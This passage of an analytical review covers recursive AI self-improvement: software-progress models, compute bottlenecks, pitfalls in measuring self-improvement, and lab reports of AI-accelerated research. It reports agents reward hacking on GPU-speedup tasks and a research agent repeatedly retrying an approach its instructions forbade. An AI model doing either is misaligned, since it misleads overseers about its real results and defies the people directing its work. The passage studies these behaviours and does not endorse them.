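| Update signal and evaluator | No direct equivalent; a misleading signal wastes research effort | How much effort is wasted |
| Loop closure | A possible delay while people review changes | How much of the research AI does |
| Automated research | The link from S back to the speed of research | How strong the link is |
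| Change to the improving procedure, including meta co-evolution | A possible change in c or r | Which of them changes, and by how much |
| No category of its own | Chip technology and chip production | The feedback from better or more plentiful chips |

Nearly all the surveys' categories fall inside the software loop, but a method's place in the table doesn't mean it contributes much to the loop. Eth and Davidson measure an improvement by how much it increases the AI research that AI can do. By this standard, Voyager's saved program for making a stone shovel in Minecraft contributes nothing, though the surveys rightly count it as a lasting change to the agent's tools. A-Evolve-Training, which found a training recipe for logic puzzles, might contribute something, but only if developers used its improved recipes on a model that does AI research.

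An improvement can help research by letting AI do the same work with less computing or by making new work possible. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates these effects. In its model, a 1% advance in technology raises the research that AI produces per unit of computing by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. GenericAgent became more efficient when it used fewer tokens to repeat a task. An agent that learned to choose good research questions would gain a capability. The surveys' main categories don't separate the two kinds of gain, since either could come from a note in memory or from new weights.

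It is easy to confuse c with r when an improving procedure changes. Suppose a new procedure makes all research twice as fast, which doubles c. With r = 0.5, the doubling times fall from 12, 24 and 48 months to 6, 12 and 24. Progress still slows down, and only a higher r could reverse that. So even if an AI company truthfully reported that AI had doubled its research speed, we would not know from that alone whether its progress would keep accelerating.

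None of the surveys measures r for the methods it classifies. Measuring it would require a record of cumulative research effort and a scale on which a doubling of software is meaningful. Most of the experiments measure the percentage of tasks solved. A rise from 20% to 40% doubles the score, but the agent may not be twice as useful to researchers, and the score can double only once more because it cannot exceed 100%.

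The surveys' formal objectives don't ask for acceleration either. As explained earlier, Gao and colleagues aim to maximise an agent's total utility over a sequence of tasks. Consider two agents that each attempt five tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 3.72 |
| Agent B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 1.80 |

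Agent A's gains shrink each time, from 0.20 to 0.02, while Agent B's double each time, from 0.05 to 0.40. A does better on Gao's objective. Someone worried about an intelligence explosion would watch B more closely, though five scores between 0 and 1 would be weak evidence of a lasting trend.

The word "acceleration" can refer to earning reward faster rather than improving faster. Ren and colleagues describe the success-story algorithm, which Schmidhuber developed in the 1990s, as enforcing "long-term reward accelerations". The algorithm undoes a program's changes to itself unless the program has since earned reward at a faster rate. A program that used to earn 10 points an hour and now earns 12 passes this test, even if its next improvement takes longer than the last.

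### AlphaEvolve in both vocabularies

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the case that most clearly belongs to both discussions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores candidate programs.
2. The system takes programs from its database and puts them in prompts for language models.
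3. The models write modifications to the code.
4. The system compiles the new programs and runs the evaluator on them.
5. The best correct programs go into the database, and the search continues from there. The selection also preserves some variety, so that the search doesn't concentrate on one design too early.

According to Chen, Wang and Qu, this search produced faster code for matrix multiplication, better work scheduling in Google's data centres, and simpler circuits for AI chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites Google DeepMind's report that the discoveries cut a large language model's training time by 1%.

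The surveys' disagreement about whether AlphaEvolve is self-evolving matters less in the debate about an intelligence explosion. Faster training lets Google train a better model on the same chips, and a later version of AlphaEvolve could use that model, so the speedup raises S even though AlphaEvolve hasn't modified itself. The data-centre savings also belong to the software loop, since they get more work out of existing machines. The circuit designs belong to the chip-technology loop and help only once a chip containing them is made. Chen, Wang and Qu call AlphaEvolve the clearest existing example of AI output compounding into AI development.

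AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in training time is real but small on the scale of this debate. Halving training time would take 69 successive savings of that size. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, and at that pace the field gains 1% in less than three days. AlphaEvolve's saving came on top of other progress, and even a small saving is worth a lot to a company that spends heavily on training. But it is a single gain, and estimating r would require data on a series of gains and the effort each one took.

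People also remain in this loop. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applied AlphaEvolve to mathematics, notes that the user typically provides the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied how experts work with the system and found that writing down the goal was often the hard part. The experts noticed some missing constraints only after the search had exploited the gaps, so they spent many months revising what they asked for. If each search needs this much human preparation, a better model won't speed up research proportionally, contrary to what the simple equations assume.

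Such systems are nevertheless spreading. Engineers have applied AlphaEvolve's approach to code layout in Google-scale computing centres and to encryption that lets a computer process data without decrypting it. Chen, Wang and Qu consider this routine engineering by now. They also describe POISE, a 2026 system that searches for new reinforcement-learning algorithms for training language models. It comes closer to the loop in the equations, because its discoveries could help train the models that run the next search.

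Results like these are partly due to the search program around the model. Chen, Wang and Qu cite LEVI, a system in which a better-designed search made up for using smaller language models. A better search counts as a software improvement, but if engineers designed it, it is not evidence that the model is improving itself.

### Whether computing power limits a software explosion

In the simple model, doubling S doubles the speed of research even if the number of chips stays fixed. This may be wrong, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried to estimate how far additional thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power.

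The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily thought can replace computing in research. If σ is above 1, researchers can largely make up for limited computing by thinking more, for instance by designing smaller experiments or choosing them more carefully. If σ is below 1, research needs both, and a growing population of AI researchers would eventually get little done without more chips.

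When σ is above 1, an intelligence explosion is possible if the benefit of a growing AI workforce outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding improvements. When σ is below 1, adding researchers can't raise research effort past a certain ceiling, so an explosion is possible only if ideas become so much easier to find that even a fixed team of human researchers could set one off. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

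To estimate σ, they collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies responded by using much more computing per employee, computing and employees are probably good substitutes.

The first estimate of σ was 2.58, well above 1. If σ is that high, a lack of computing power would not by itself prevent a software explosion.

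The second estimate instead measured computing by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest model. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as computing became cheaper. The resulting estimate was σ = −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, a company that could afford only 20 of these experiments a year would gain nothing from a million additional AI researchers.

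The two estimates use the same companies and years, so their disagreement depends on what counts as a useful experiment. If small experiments reliably predict how a large model will behave, counting raw computing power is reasonable. If researchers can settle important questions only at nearly full scale, the second measure, which accounts for the size of the largest models, is better. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between them. The first estimate has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer.

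The data are weak in both cases. A news report put OpenAI's research computing at a third of its training computing in 2024, and the calculation assumes the same ratio for all four companies in every year. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments hardly changed for a decade. The staff figures include people who don't do research, and many wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. The analysis also assumes that AI did none of the research before 2025, so it can't show whether AI researchers would use computing the same way human ones do.

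Forethought's model sets σ to exactly 1, between the two estimates, so its forecast depends on an assumption that the best available data cannot confirm. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves limits on training and experimental compute out of its model, so its conditions for an explosion don't address this objection.

Besides computing for experiments, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data, the computing needed to train models and the computing needed to run them as possible bottlenecks. Human labour becomes a bottleneck if AI can do only some parts of research. Adding more AI programmers would then help less and less, because finished code would pile up while people decided what to test.

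### Bounded loops and open-ended ones

Despite these uncertainties, some surveys present their subject as a step towards superintelligence. The title of the survey by Gao and colleagues ends with "on the Path to Artificial Super Intelligence". Its opening figure shows a line from language models through agents and self-evolving agents to a hypothetical superintelligence, with intelligence and adaptivity rising along the way. But the text describes fully autonomous self-evolution as an aspiration rather than the current norm, and the figure's caption leaves open what comes after self-evolving agents. The figure gives no reason to expect progress along this line to accelerate.

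Ren and colleagues open with Good's sentence about the last invention. They note that his idea lacked a mathematical or algorithmic framework, and they present later work on self-modifying programs as supplying one. Their own equation specifies how an agent's experience leads to a lasting change, but not how the size or speed of one change affects the next, so it doesn't fill the gap in Good's argument.

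Chen, Wang and Qu, the most cautious of the three, build their survey around a distinction between two kinds of improvement. Bounded self-refinement, which they describe as convergent, improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended recursive self-improvement changes both the system and the criteria or machinery used to improve it, with no fixed external standard. They place nearly all current research in the bounded category.

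This distinction is useful for judging oversight, because a fixed standard gives people something to check. It is less useful for predicting speed, because whether the evaluator is fixed doesn't determine whether r is above 1. A system can finish a fixed goal like "solve these 500 coding problems", but "train an equally good model with less computing" is also fixed, and a system might double training efficiency many times before reaching a physical limit. If the computing saved each time were used to find the next saving, a bounded loop could accelerate. An open-ended loop could also stall, for instance if the system kept changing its criteria without getting better at anything.

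Chen, Wang and Qu offer a second contrast, between a growing toolbox and a takeoff. A student who records mistakes and corrects the method behind them can reuse the better method on new problems, while a student who only checks final answers has to start again each time. Agents can likewise accumulate methods as stored skills, procedures and records of failed attempts. If most of the lasting gains are of this kind, mature systems may have an ever wider range of tested methods while the underlying model's ability grows much more slowly.

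Their survey gives one reason to doubt that agents can write useful skills for themselves. On the SkillsBench benchmark, skills written by people raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while skills written by language models gave no measurable gain. Several newer methods test and revise the skills before an agent uses them, with the aim of closing this gap.

A toolbox could also contribute to a takeoff. Eth and Davidson count scaffolds as software, so a library of methods for doing AI research raises S just as better weights do. If the library made it easier to find the next useful method, its growth might accelerate even with the model's weights unchanged.

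### Whether the language overstates the progress

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an opinion article for Tech Policy Press, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objects to the vocabulary itself and asks what the "self" refers to. An improving system usually includes a model, an automatic test and the people who chose the test, and the model couldn't have improved without the other two. AlphaEvolve fits this description. Salvaggio also argues that many copies of one model share the same training and so lack the variety that sustained improvement needs. He compares such a closed system to a microphone picking up sound from its own loudspeaker.

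As evidence, he cites a 2026 study that gave agents the research questions from unpublished machine-learning papers and had the papers' human authors grade the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they did badly at deciding what evidence would settle the question and kept going with approaches that had clearly failed. These failures are a serious problem for any model that assumes AI can do all the research. But agents can sometimes change course, as A-Evolve-Training did with the help of an external leaderboard.

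These systems may still have large effects, even if "self-evolving" is too grand a name for them. Chen, Wang and Qu note that the theoretical limits on closed loops don't apply to bounded improvement under human direction. In an essay that the survey discusses, Anthropic calls this combination "compounding efficiency". People choose the goals, AI does more and more of the work, and each generation of tools helps to build the next. Chen, Wang and Qu think leading AI companies may already work this way.

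Partial automation can speed up research a lot, even before AI does all of it. Eth and Davidson give the example of AI automating 95% of research tasks. Human researchers could then put all their time into the remaining 5%, which would receive 20 times as much human effort as before. Progress would speed up until those tasks, or a shortage of computing power, became the limit.

Software could improve dramatically even in a "fizzle". Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. If the first took a month, the next four would take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve 32-fold in 300 days, even though progress would be slowing throughout. They assumed the one-month starting point for illustration. If the first doubling took 12 months, the same five doublings would take about ten years.

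## Testing whether reported improvement is real and compounds

Most papers on self-improving agents report one score from before the changes and a higher one from after. The second score may be higher because of luck, extra computing, or a test that resembled the training tasks. Even a real gain doesn't show that the next one will come faster.

Gao and colleagues name four goals for evaluation: adaptivity, generalisation, efficiency and safety. They also distinguish static tests from short-horizon and long-horizon tests. Wu, Xu and colleagues use three criteria: whether an agent gets better at tasks, retains its capabilities and improves its update procedure. The last has no direct counterpart among Gao's goals, since an agent can adapt well without changing how it learns. When Wu, Xu and colleagues compare studies, they look for independent tests, resource controls, tests of transfer and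 evaluation over several rounds.

Combining the two lists gives six checks:

1. Measure what the test reports when nothing has improved.
2. Give the old and new versions the same computing budget.
3. Test on tasks that played no part in training or in choosing the new version.
4. Check that the new version can still do what the old one could.
5. Run several rounds and record the gain from each.
6. Find out whether the later version is better at producing improvements than the earlier one.

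The order of the checks matters because each one relies on those before it. Measuring whether gains are growing is pointless if the test also shows gains for an agent that never changed.

### What a test reports when nothing has changed

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran an untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen model through the same evaluation as several trained copies. The untrained model was frozen, so any change in its results had to be measurement error.

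Many studies give a model one attempt at each problem, with settings meant to make its answers repeatable. On 200 mathematics problems, the frozen model appeared to learn six and forget nine between two such tests. The main cause was batching, in which a server processes many requests together. In a separate comparison, 16 of the 200 results changed between tests with batching, but only 4 changed when the researchers sent requests one at a time. Estimating each problem's success rate from 128 attempts reduced the original 15 apparent changes to one.

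Another common statistic, meant to detect new abilities, counts problems that a model never solved in its first set of attempts but solved at least once after training. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the frozen model missed 25 problems in the first test and solved 7 of them (28%) in the second. Chance alone can produce such gains. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 53% chance of failing all 128 attempts in the first test. If it does, it still has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the second, which would make the problem look newly learned.

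Requiring two successes instead of one removed all seven false gains. But when the researchers compared eleven separate tests of the untrained model with one another, the stricter rule still produced an average false-gain rate of 5.8%. They finally pooled those tests, for 1,408 attempts per problem, and statistically tested each trained model's result against the pool. When they held out each of the eleven tests, this method found no false gains. These baselines require little extra work because every experiment starts by testing the untrained model, but four baselines were too few.

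With this method, Xu and colleagues compared distillation from a larger model with three kinds of self-training. Distillation raised accuracy on AIME from about 18% to between 31% and 34% in all three runs. Fine-tuning on answers that won a majority vote changed accuracy by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points in three runs that differed only in random seed, so the first run alone would have suggested a modest improvement.

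Distillation and self-training differed more clearly on the 22 problems that the untrained model almost never solved. Distillation improved 8 to 11 of them in each run, while self-training improved zero to two. This fits the view that self-training mostly makes a model use its existing abilities more consistently. However, on the ten problems that the model had never solved, the difference was too small to be statistically significant. The training also lasted only three rounds and covered one family of models, so longer self-training might do better.

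### Equal budgets and unfamiliar tasks

AIDE², a system from the start-up Weco, applies the next two checks unusually well. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-day run in which one agent rewrote the code of another. The second agent does machine-learning research, for instance by repeatedly editing a training program to raise its score. Every version had the same dollar budget for a given task, which covered both the model's tokens and running its solutions. The research agent could see a public score while it worked, but the system kept or rejected each rewrite based on a hidden score.

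The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven beat the best version at the time. The hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749.

Seven successive records are weaker evidence of improvement than they seem. If the starting agent and its 99 rewrites had all received random scores from the same distribution, the rewrites would still have set about four records on average (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2). Two further runs produced only two and four accepted rewrites.

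The better evidence comes from four benchmarks that were not used to choose which rewrites to keep, because a lucky score during selection would not carry over to them. The final agent matched or beat the production agent on all four, including one that involved improving a weather-forecasting program, a kind of task absent from the selection. The version from step 47 beat the final one on two of the four, so the later rewrites did not improve results on every benchmark.

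Besides fixing a budget, researchers can account for resource use by reporting performance per output token, as Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) do in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*. Their method, MASS, uses the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in every role.

1. The model writes a workflow for a team of its own copies, specifying what each copy does and what information it passes on.
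2. The copies carry out a research task. The model compares the result with the best so far and revises the workflow.
3. Once it has a good workflow for each task, the model makes 18 attempts at the task, ranks them and trains on the best ones.
4. The trained model takes over all the roles in the next cycle.

After two cycles, the model scored 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per output token as the original on four research benchmarks. The scores themselves changed by very different amounts.

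| Benchmark | Original model | After two cycles | Increase in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLR-Bench | 1.58 | 2.40 | 52% |
| AstaBench | 0.053 | 0.067 | 26% |
| ScienceAgentBench | 28.8% | 31.7% | 10% |
| DSBench | 0.473 | 0.482 | 2% |

On DSBench, the increase was smaller than the variation between trials, so the gain per token there came almost entirely from shorter output. Shorter output saves money, but it doesn't show that the research got better. The measure also leaves out the computation used to produce the improvement. Training in the first cycle took about 19 hours on six H100 processors, not counting the search for workflows.

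MASS also shows why the choice of tasks matters. Two judges from outside the loop, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, compared the first-cycle model's work with the original model's. The first-cycle model won 68.3% of comparisons on a set of five tasks, four of them training tasks, but only 53.9% on three tasks held out from training. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap, but the lower figure better indicates how the model would do on new work.

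### Losses that an average hides

Average accuracy can rise even when a model gets worse at many individual problems. Xu and colleagues tested their models on 1,163 mathematics problems near the limit of what the original model could do. STaR raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but the model lost 106 problems that it had usually solved before training. With training on majority votes, it lost 88. For comparison, the frozen model typically "lost" 8 when tested as often. The researchers chose these problems to make losses visible, so the counts do not measure how much a model would forget in ordinary use.

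Some apparent losses are measurement errors. The distilled model picked up its teacher's wordy style, and the share of its answers that hit the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. Counting those answers as failures made the most effective method look like the most destructive one. In a safety test with ten prompts, the model refused 10 percentage points fewer harmful requests after self-training, but this result did not hold up with 50 prompts.

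The training signal can also fail to show real damage. In a third kind of self-training, which used the majority vote as a reward for reinforcement learning, the model ended up repeating itself endlessly in all three runs. During one of these collapses, the accuracy of the vote rose from 77.9% to 85.1%.

In the MASS experiment, the model's score on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, fell from 37.3% to 35.2% over two cycles. The drop may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the gains on research tasks extended to command-line tasks.

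AIDE²'s final agent engaged in reward hacking less often than its starting agent, although nobody had selected for this. Srikanth and colleagues asked the agents to speed up GPU code, then identified reward hacking by checking whether the speed-up survived in a real training program. The rate fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for Weco's production agent, but the fall amounts to only about nine of 38 test cases. The final agent's prompts include a standing reminder that hidden data will decide its score, which may have helped, but the experiment doesn't identify which rewrites lowered the rate.

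### Training repeatedly without learning how to train

A system can keep updating a model without learning anything about how to update it. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this "scientific amnesia" in *Repeated post-training is not Self-improving*. At Meta, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on pairs of better and worse answers in successive campaigns, each starting from the model the previous one produced.

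Before each campaign, one of five methods chose settings such as the learning rate. The simplest chose at random or followed a fixed schedule. The most elaborate was a small language model with a memory of earlier campaigns. The team proposed looking for five signs of amnesia:

- The system repeats strategies that have already failed.
- It falls further and further behind the best strategy known so far.
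- Settings that used to work stop working on related tasks.
- It has to rediscover settings that it had already found.
- The outcome depends heavily on the order of the campaigns.

The researchers first ran a chain of three coding campaigns with each of the five methods. Four methods had a lower best score in the third campaign than in the first, and only the fixed schedule improved.

This is suggestive but weak evidence of amnesia. Three of the four drops were 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each chain ran once. The campaigns used easy, hard and medium problems in that order, so a lower score at the end could mean that the problems were harder. When Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to three runs per method, reusing the best earlier settings did best and the fixed schedule showed no change, but none of the differences between methods was statistically reliable. They claim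 only to have defined and observed the problem, and they don't recommend any of the five methods as a cure.

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) gives a more direct example. A research agent tried at least six times to train a model for 100 passes through its data, although this had failed before and the agent's instructions explicitly told it not to try again. Each time it found a reason to think the circumstances were different.

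*CoEvoBench* (2026) tests whether language models can keep improving an agent system using feedback from earlier attempts. In 25 of 28 runs that improved on the starting system and passed an audit, the first gain was the largest. Part of this pattern would appear even in a random search, where the best score so far also tends to level off. But if each improvement made the next one larger, one would expect the opposite pattern.

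### Two systems with the same total gain

Suppose two coding agents, A and B, edit their own control code between tasks and keep an edit if more tests pass. Engineers audit the results before releasing a new version. Every round costs the same, and the scores come from a test that satisfies the first four checks.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
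| A's score | 40 | 56 | 64 | 68 | 70 | 71 |
| A's gain | | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| B's score | 40 | 41 | 43 | 47 | 55 | 71 |
| B's gain | | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Both agents gain 31 points, an average of 6.2 per round, and each survey would put both in the same category. Gao and colleagues would say that both agents change their architecture between tasks in response to an external reward. Ren and colleagues would classify both cases as a change to the scaffold based on experience, and Chen, Wang and Qu would classify them as improvement during deployment with a human on the loop.

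We can distinguish the two by their gain per round at equal cost, although noise makes the difference harder to see. If repeated tests of an unchanged agent differed by about 2 points, B's first two gains could be luck, leaving only three gains to judge a trend by.

The engineers cannot tell from the gains alone why B speeds up. It may have become a better improver, or its early edits may have removed an obstacle that limited later ones. To find out, they could have B's original version and its round-4 version each improve the round-4 code on the same budget. The round-4 version gains 16 points. B has become a better improver if the original version gains only 4, but not if the original also gains 16.

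The same comparison could change the conclusion about A. Its round-4 version gained 1 point in the last round, but its original version might have gained only half a point from the same starting code. A would then have become better at making improvements, but the remaining problems would have become harder at a faster rate. This happens in the simple model of software progress when r is below 1.

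*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) turns this idea into a formal test. A system shows "positive recursive gain" if it helps produce a successor that can make either a comparable further improvement with less work or a greater one with the same resources. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, sets a similar standard for its level L3. The old and new improvers must start from the same learner with equal budgets, and the new one must produce the greater gain on an independent test.

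Other authors use "compounding" more loosely. In *Compounding Physical RSI* (2026), a loop compounds if each generation of a robot's control system addresses the previous generation's failures and passes on a verified version for the next to build on. A and B could both meet that definition, so a paper that reports compounding improvement may not be reporting acceleration.

### Whether the later version is the better improver

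In AIDE²'s eight-day run, Weco's production agent wrote all 99 rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted rewrite became the starting code for the next round. But the improved agents did none of the rewriting, so the run shows a fixed improver succeeding several times.

In a separate experiment, the "ignition test", the improved agent from step 47 and the production agent each had three 50-step attempts at improving the same starting code. Their average final scores were almost identical, at 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent came close to its final score after about 20 steps and the production agent after about 40, but the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive.

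*AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026) describes Weco's scale, which separates claims of self-improvement into levels. Level 1 requires self-improvement to be more cost-effective than human research and development. Level 2 requires the improved agent to be a better improver, and Level 3 requires progress to keep accelerating on the same budget. Weco, which released AIDE² in July 2026, claims only Level 1.

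A model's skill at AI research doesn't show that improvement compounds either. According to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on OpenAI's index of self-improvement abilities, up from 41.7% for GPT-5.5. The index covers work such as running machine-learning experiments and fixing research systems. A higher score means the model can contribute more to AI development, but not that each generation makes the next one easier to produce.

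MASS gives more positive evidence. Lee and colleagues had the original model carry out its own workflows and ones written by the first-cycle model. The first-cycle model's workflows won 64% of the comparisons. Since the same model carried out both sets, the difference came from better workflows, not better execution. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that MASS's overall results mix changes to the model's three roles as worker, judge and workflow designer. This comparison isolates workflow design, although most of its tasks had also supplied training data.

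Other researchers have compared improvers from a common starting point. In their audit, Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe MetaRSI, which makes two copies of a released system and improves one with the original improver and the other with an updated one. The updated improver did better with the same budget. A similar comparison in the audit, between an original improver and a version that had improved itself, gave mixed results.

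*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) reanalyzed the runs from the Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed modifier. It found that edits by high-scoring agents did not raise scores more than edits by weaker ones, and that the average effect of an edit worsened by 2.1 points every ten generations. These findings count against the comparison's apparent result, that better coding agents write better modifications.

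Self-editing improved the chance that an edit would produce a working agent. On SWE-bench, this happened 49% of the time when agents edited themselves and 33% of the time when the original agent did all the editing. The original agent's success rate fell from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second, as the code it was editing changed, while the self-editing agents' rate rose from 43% to 55%. Wasting fewer attempts is an advantage, but it doesn't make each successful edit more valuable.

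### Whether the evidence shows acceleration

In September 2026, Wu, Xu and colleagues saw evidence that changes last and, in limited settings, that systems become better at making improvements, but not that improvement reliably accelerates. AIDE²'s results on held-out benchmarks are good evidence that useful changes last. The workflow comparison in MASS, published in October, strengthens the case that a system can become better at making improvements.

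MASS also comes closest to showing acceleration. On the three held-out tasks, the first-cycle model won 53.9% of comparisons with the original, and the second-cycle model won 60.8% of comparisons with the first-cycle model, a larger step. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model may have become better at designing workflows and judging results, which would have helped it improve further.

Two steps on three tasks are too few to establish a trend, and other results from the same experiment don't show one. On ScienceAgentBench, the score rose by 1.6 points in the first cycle and 1.3 in the second. The model's agreement with outside judges rose from 73% to 91% and then only to 93%. Lee and colleagues leave faster gains in each cycle to future work.

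The shrinking gains in *CoEvoBench*, published in November, and the weakening edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine both suggest diminishing returns. Wu and colleagues' conclusion therefore still holds, although MASS has somewhat strengthened the case for better improvers since September.

The available experiments could easily miss a moderate effect, so this is not evidence that acceleration can't happen. Even though the improved agent in the ignition test seemed to need only half as many steps as the production agent, three runs of each were too few to rule out chance. Srikanth and colleagues judged a definitive comparison too expensive because it would need more runs and a full set of held-out tests for the agent each run produced.

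## What the surveys leave out

The surveys classify published methods, so they miss most of what happens inside leading AI companies. Such a company could probably afford the comparison of improvers that Srikanth and colleagues judged too expensive. It would have less reason to publish the result, because a detailed account of how its models help build their successors would also help its competitors. The surveys also miss what papers on these methods usually omit, such as the staff and chips behind a method or its effect on behaviour that nobody tested.

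### Work inside the leading laboratories

Anthropic's May 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement describes a progression from engineers writing all the code, through chatbots and coding agents, to agents that delegate work to other agents. In the final stage, agents would design and train their own successors. Chen, Wang and Qu repeat the essay's claims that Claude was writing over 80% of the code Anthropic merged and that choosing which problems to work on remained a bottleneck. They use the essay's stages but do not count the essay as evidence.

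The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the speed of research. If researchers spend half their time coding and half deciding what to try, and every project needs both, then making coding instant would at most double the number of projects they finish. In a note published in July by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Thomas Kwa estimated that, under one set of assumptions, AI made Anthropic's researchers 2.33 to 2.66 times as productive. Kwa adds that the true figure could be lower, because AI may write wordier code than people do, and much of the extra code may be worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

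The most informative outside account is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, a small team studied Anthropic's data on benchmarks (including scores for unreleased models), training compute and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table gives the team's estimates as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

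| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

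Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at public models could see steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos. The scores of internal models make that reading much harder to defend.

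METR's estimate is more relevant to the intelligence-explosion debate than any result in the surveys, because it concerns the pace of improvement and not the size of one gain. But it covers only one change of pace. In the simple model of software progress described earlier, research can double in speed without each later improvement arriving sooner. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, likewise writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

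In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

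On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Here the term covers AI that helps researchers design, train and debug its successors. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this process runs on its own, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026).

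These accounts may be compatible. AI could do much of the work on a new model without speeding up research overall, for instance if a shortage of chips limited its pace. Or the situation may have changed in the intervening weeks, when Google released three more Gemini 4 models. Scores for those models on the index used in October would help distinguish between these explanations.

OpenAI has published a measure of how much work its agents do. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The measure counts effort, so an agent that spends a day on a dead end adds as much as one that finds a better training method. OpenAI also said it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just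 hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people still set priorities, assess results and decide what to deploy.

OpenAI's self-improvement index measures ability at research tasks rather than effort or pace. Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026), an outside test of the same kind, scores models on autonomous research into language models. A high score on either shows that a model could do more of the research, but neither index measures how much of it a company has handed over.

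None of these reports fits into a single cell of a survey's classification table. Each cell holds a method with an identifiable target, trigger and signal, while METR's factor of two is the combined effect of many changes to models, tools and working habits. People approved some of those changes, but probably not all of them. Chen's category for automated research comes closest, but it covers individual systems such as A-Evolve-Training. An entry for "Anthropic, August to October 2026" would have to list almost every target and signal in this literature.

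Chen, Wang and Qu suggest that cost helps explain why their corpus has far fewer papers on automated research than on improvement during deployment. They point out that a study of revised answers needs only paid access to a model, while a study of training needs processors, and automated research needs infrastructure and long runs as well. They offer this as a hypothesis, since their choice of search terms also affected the counts.

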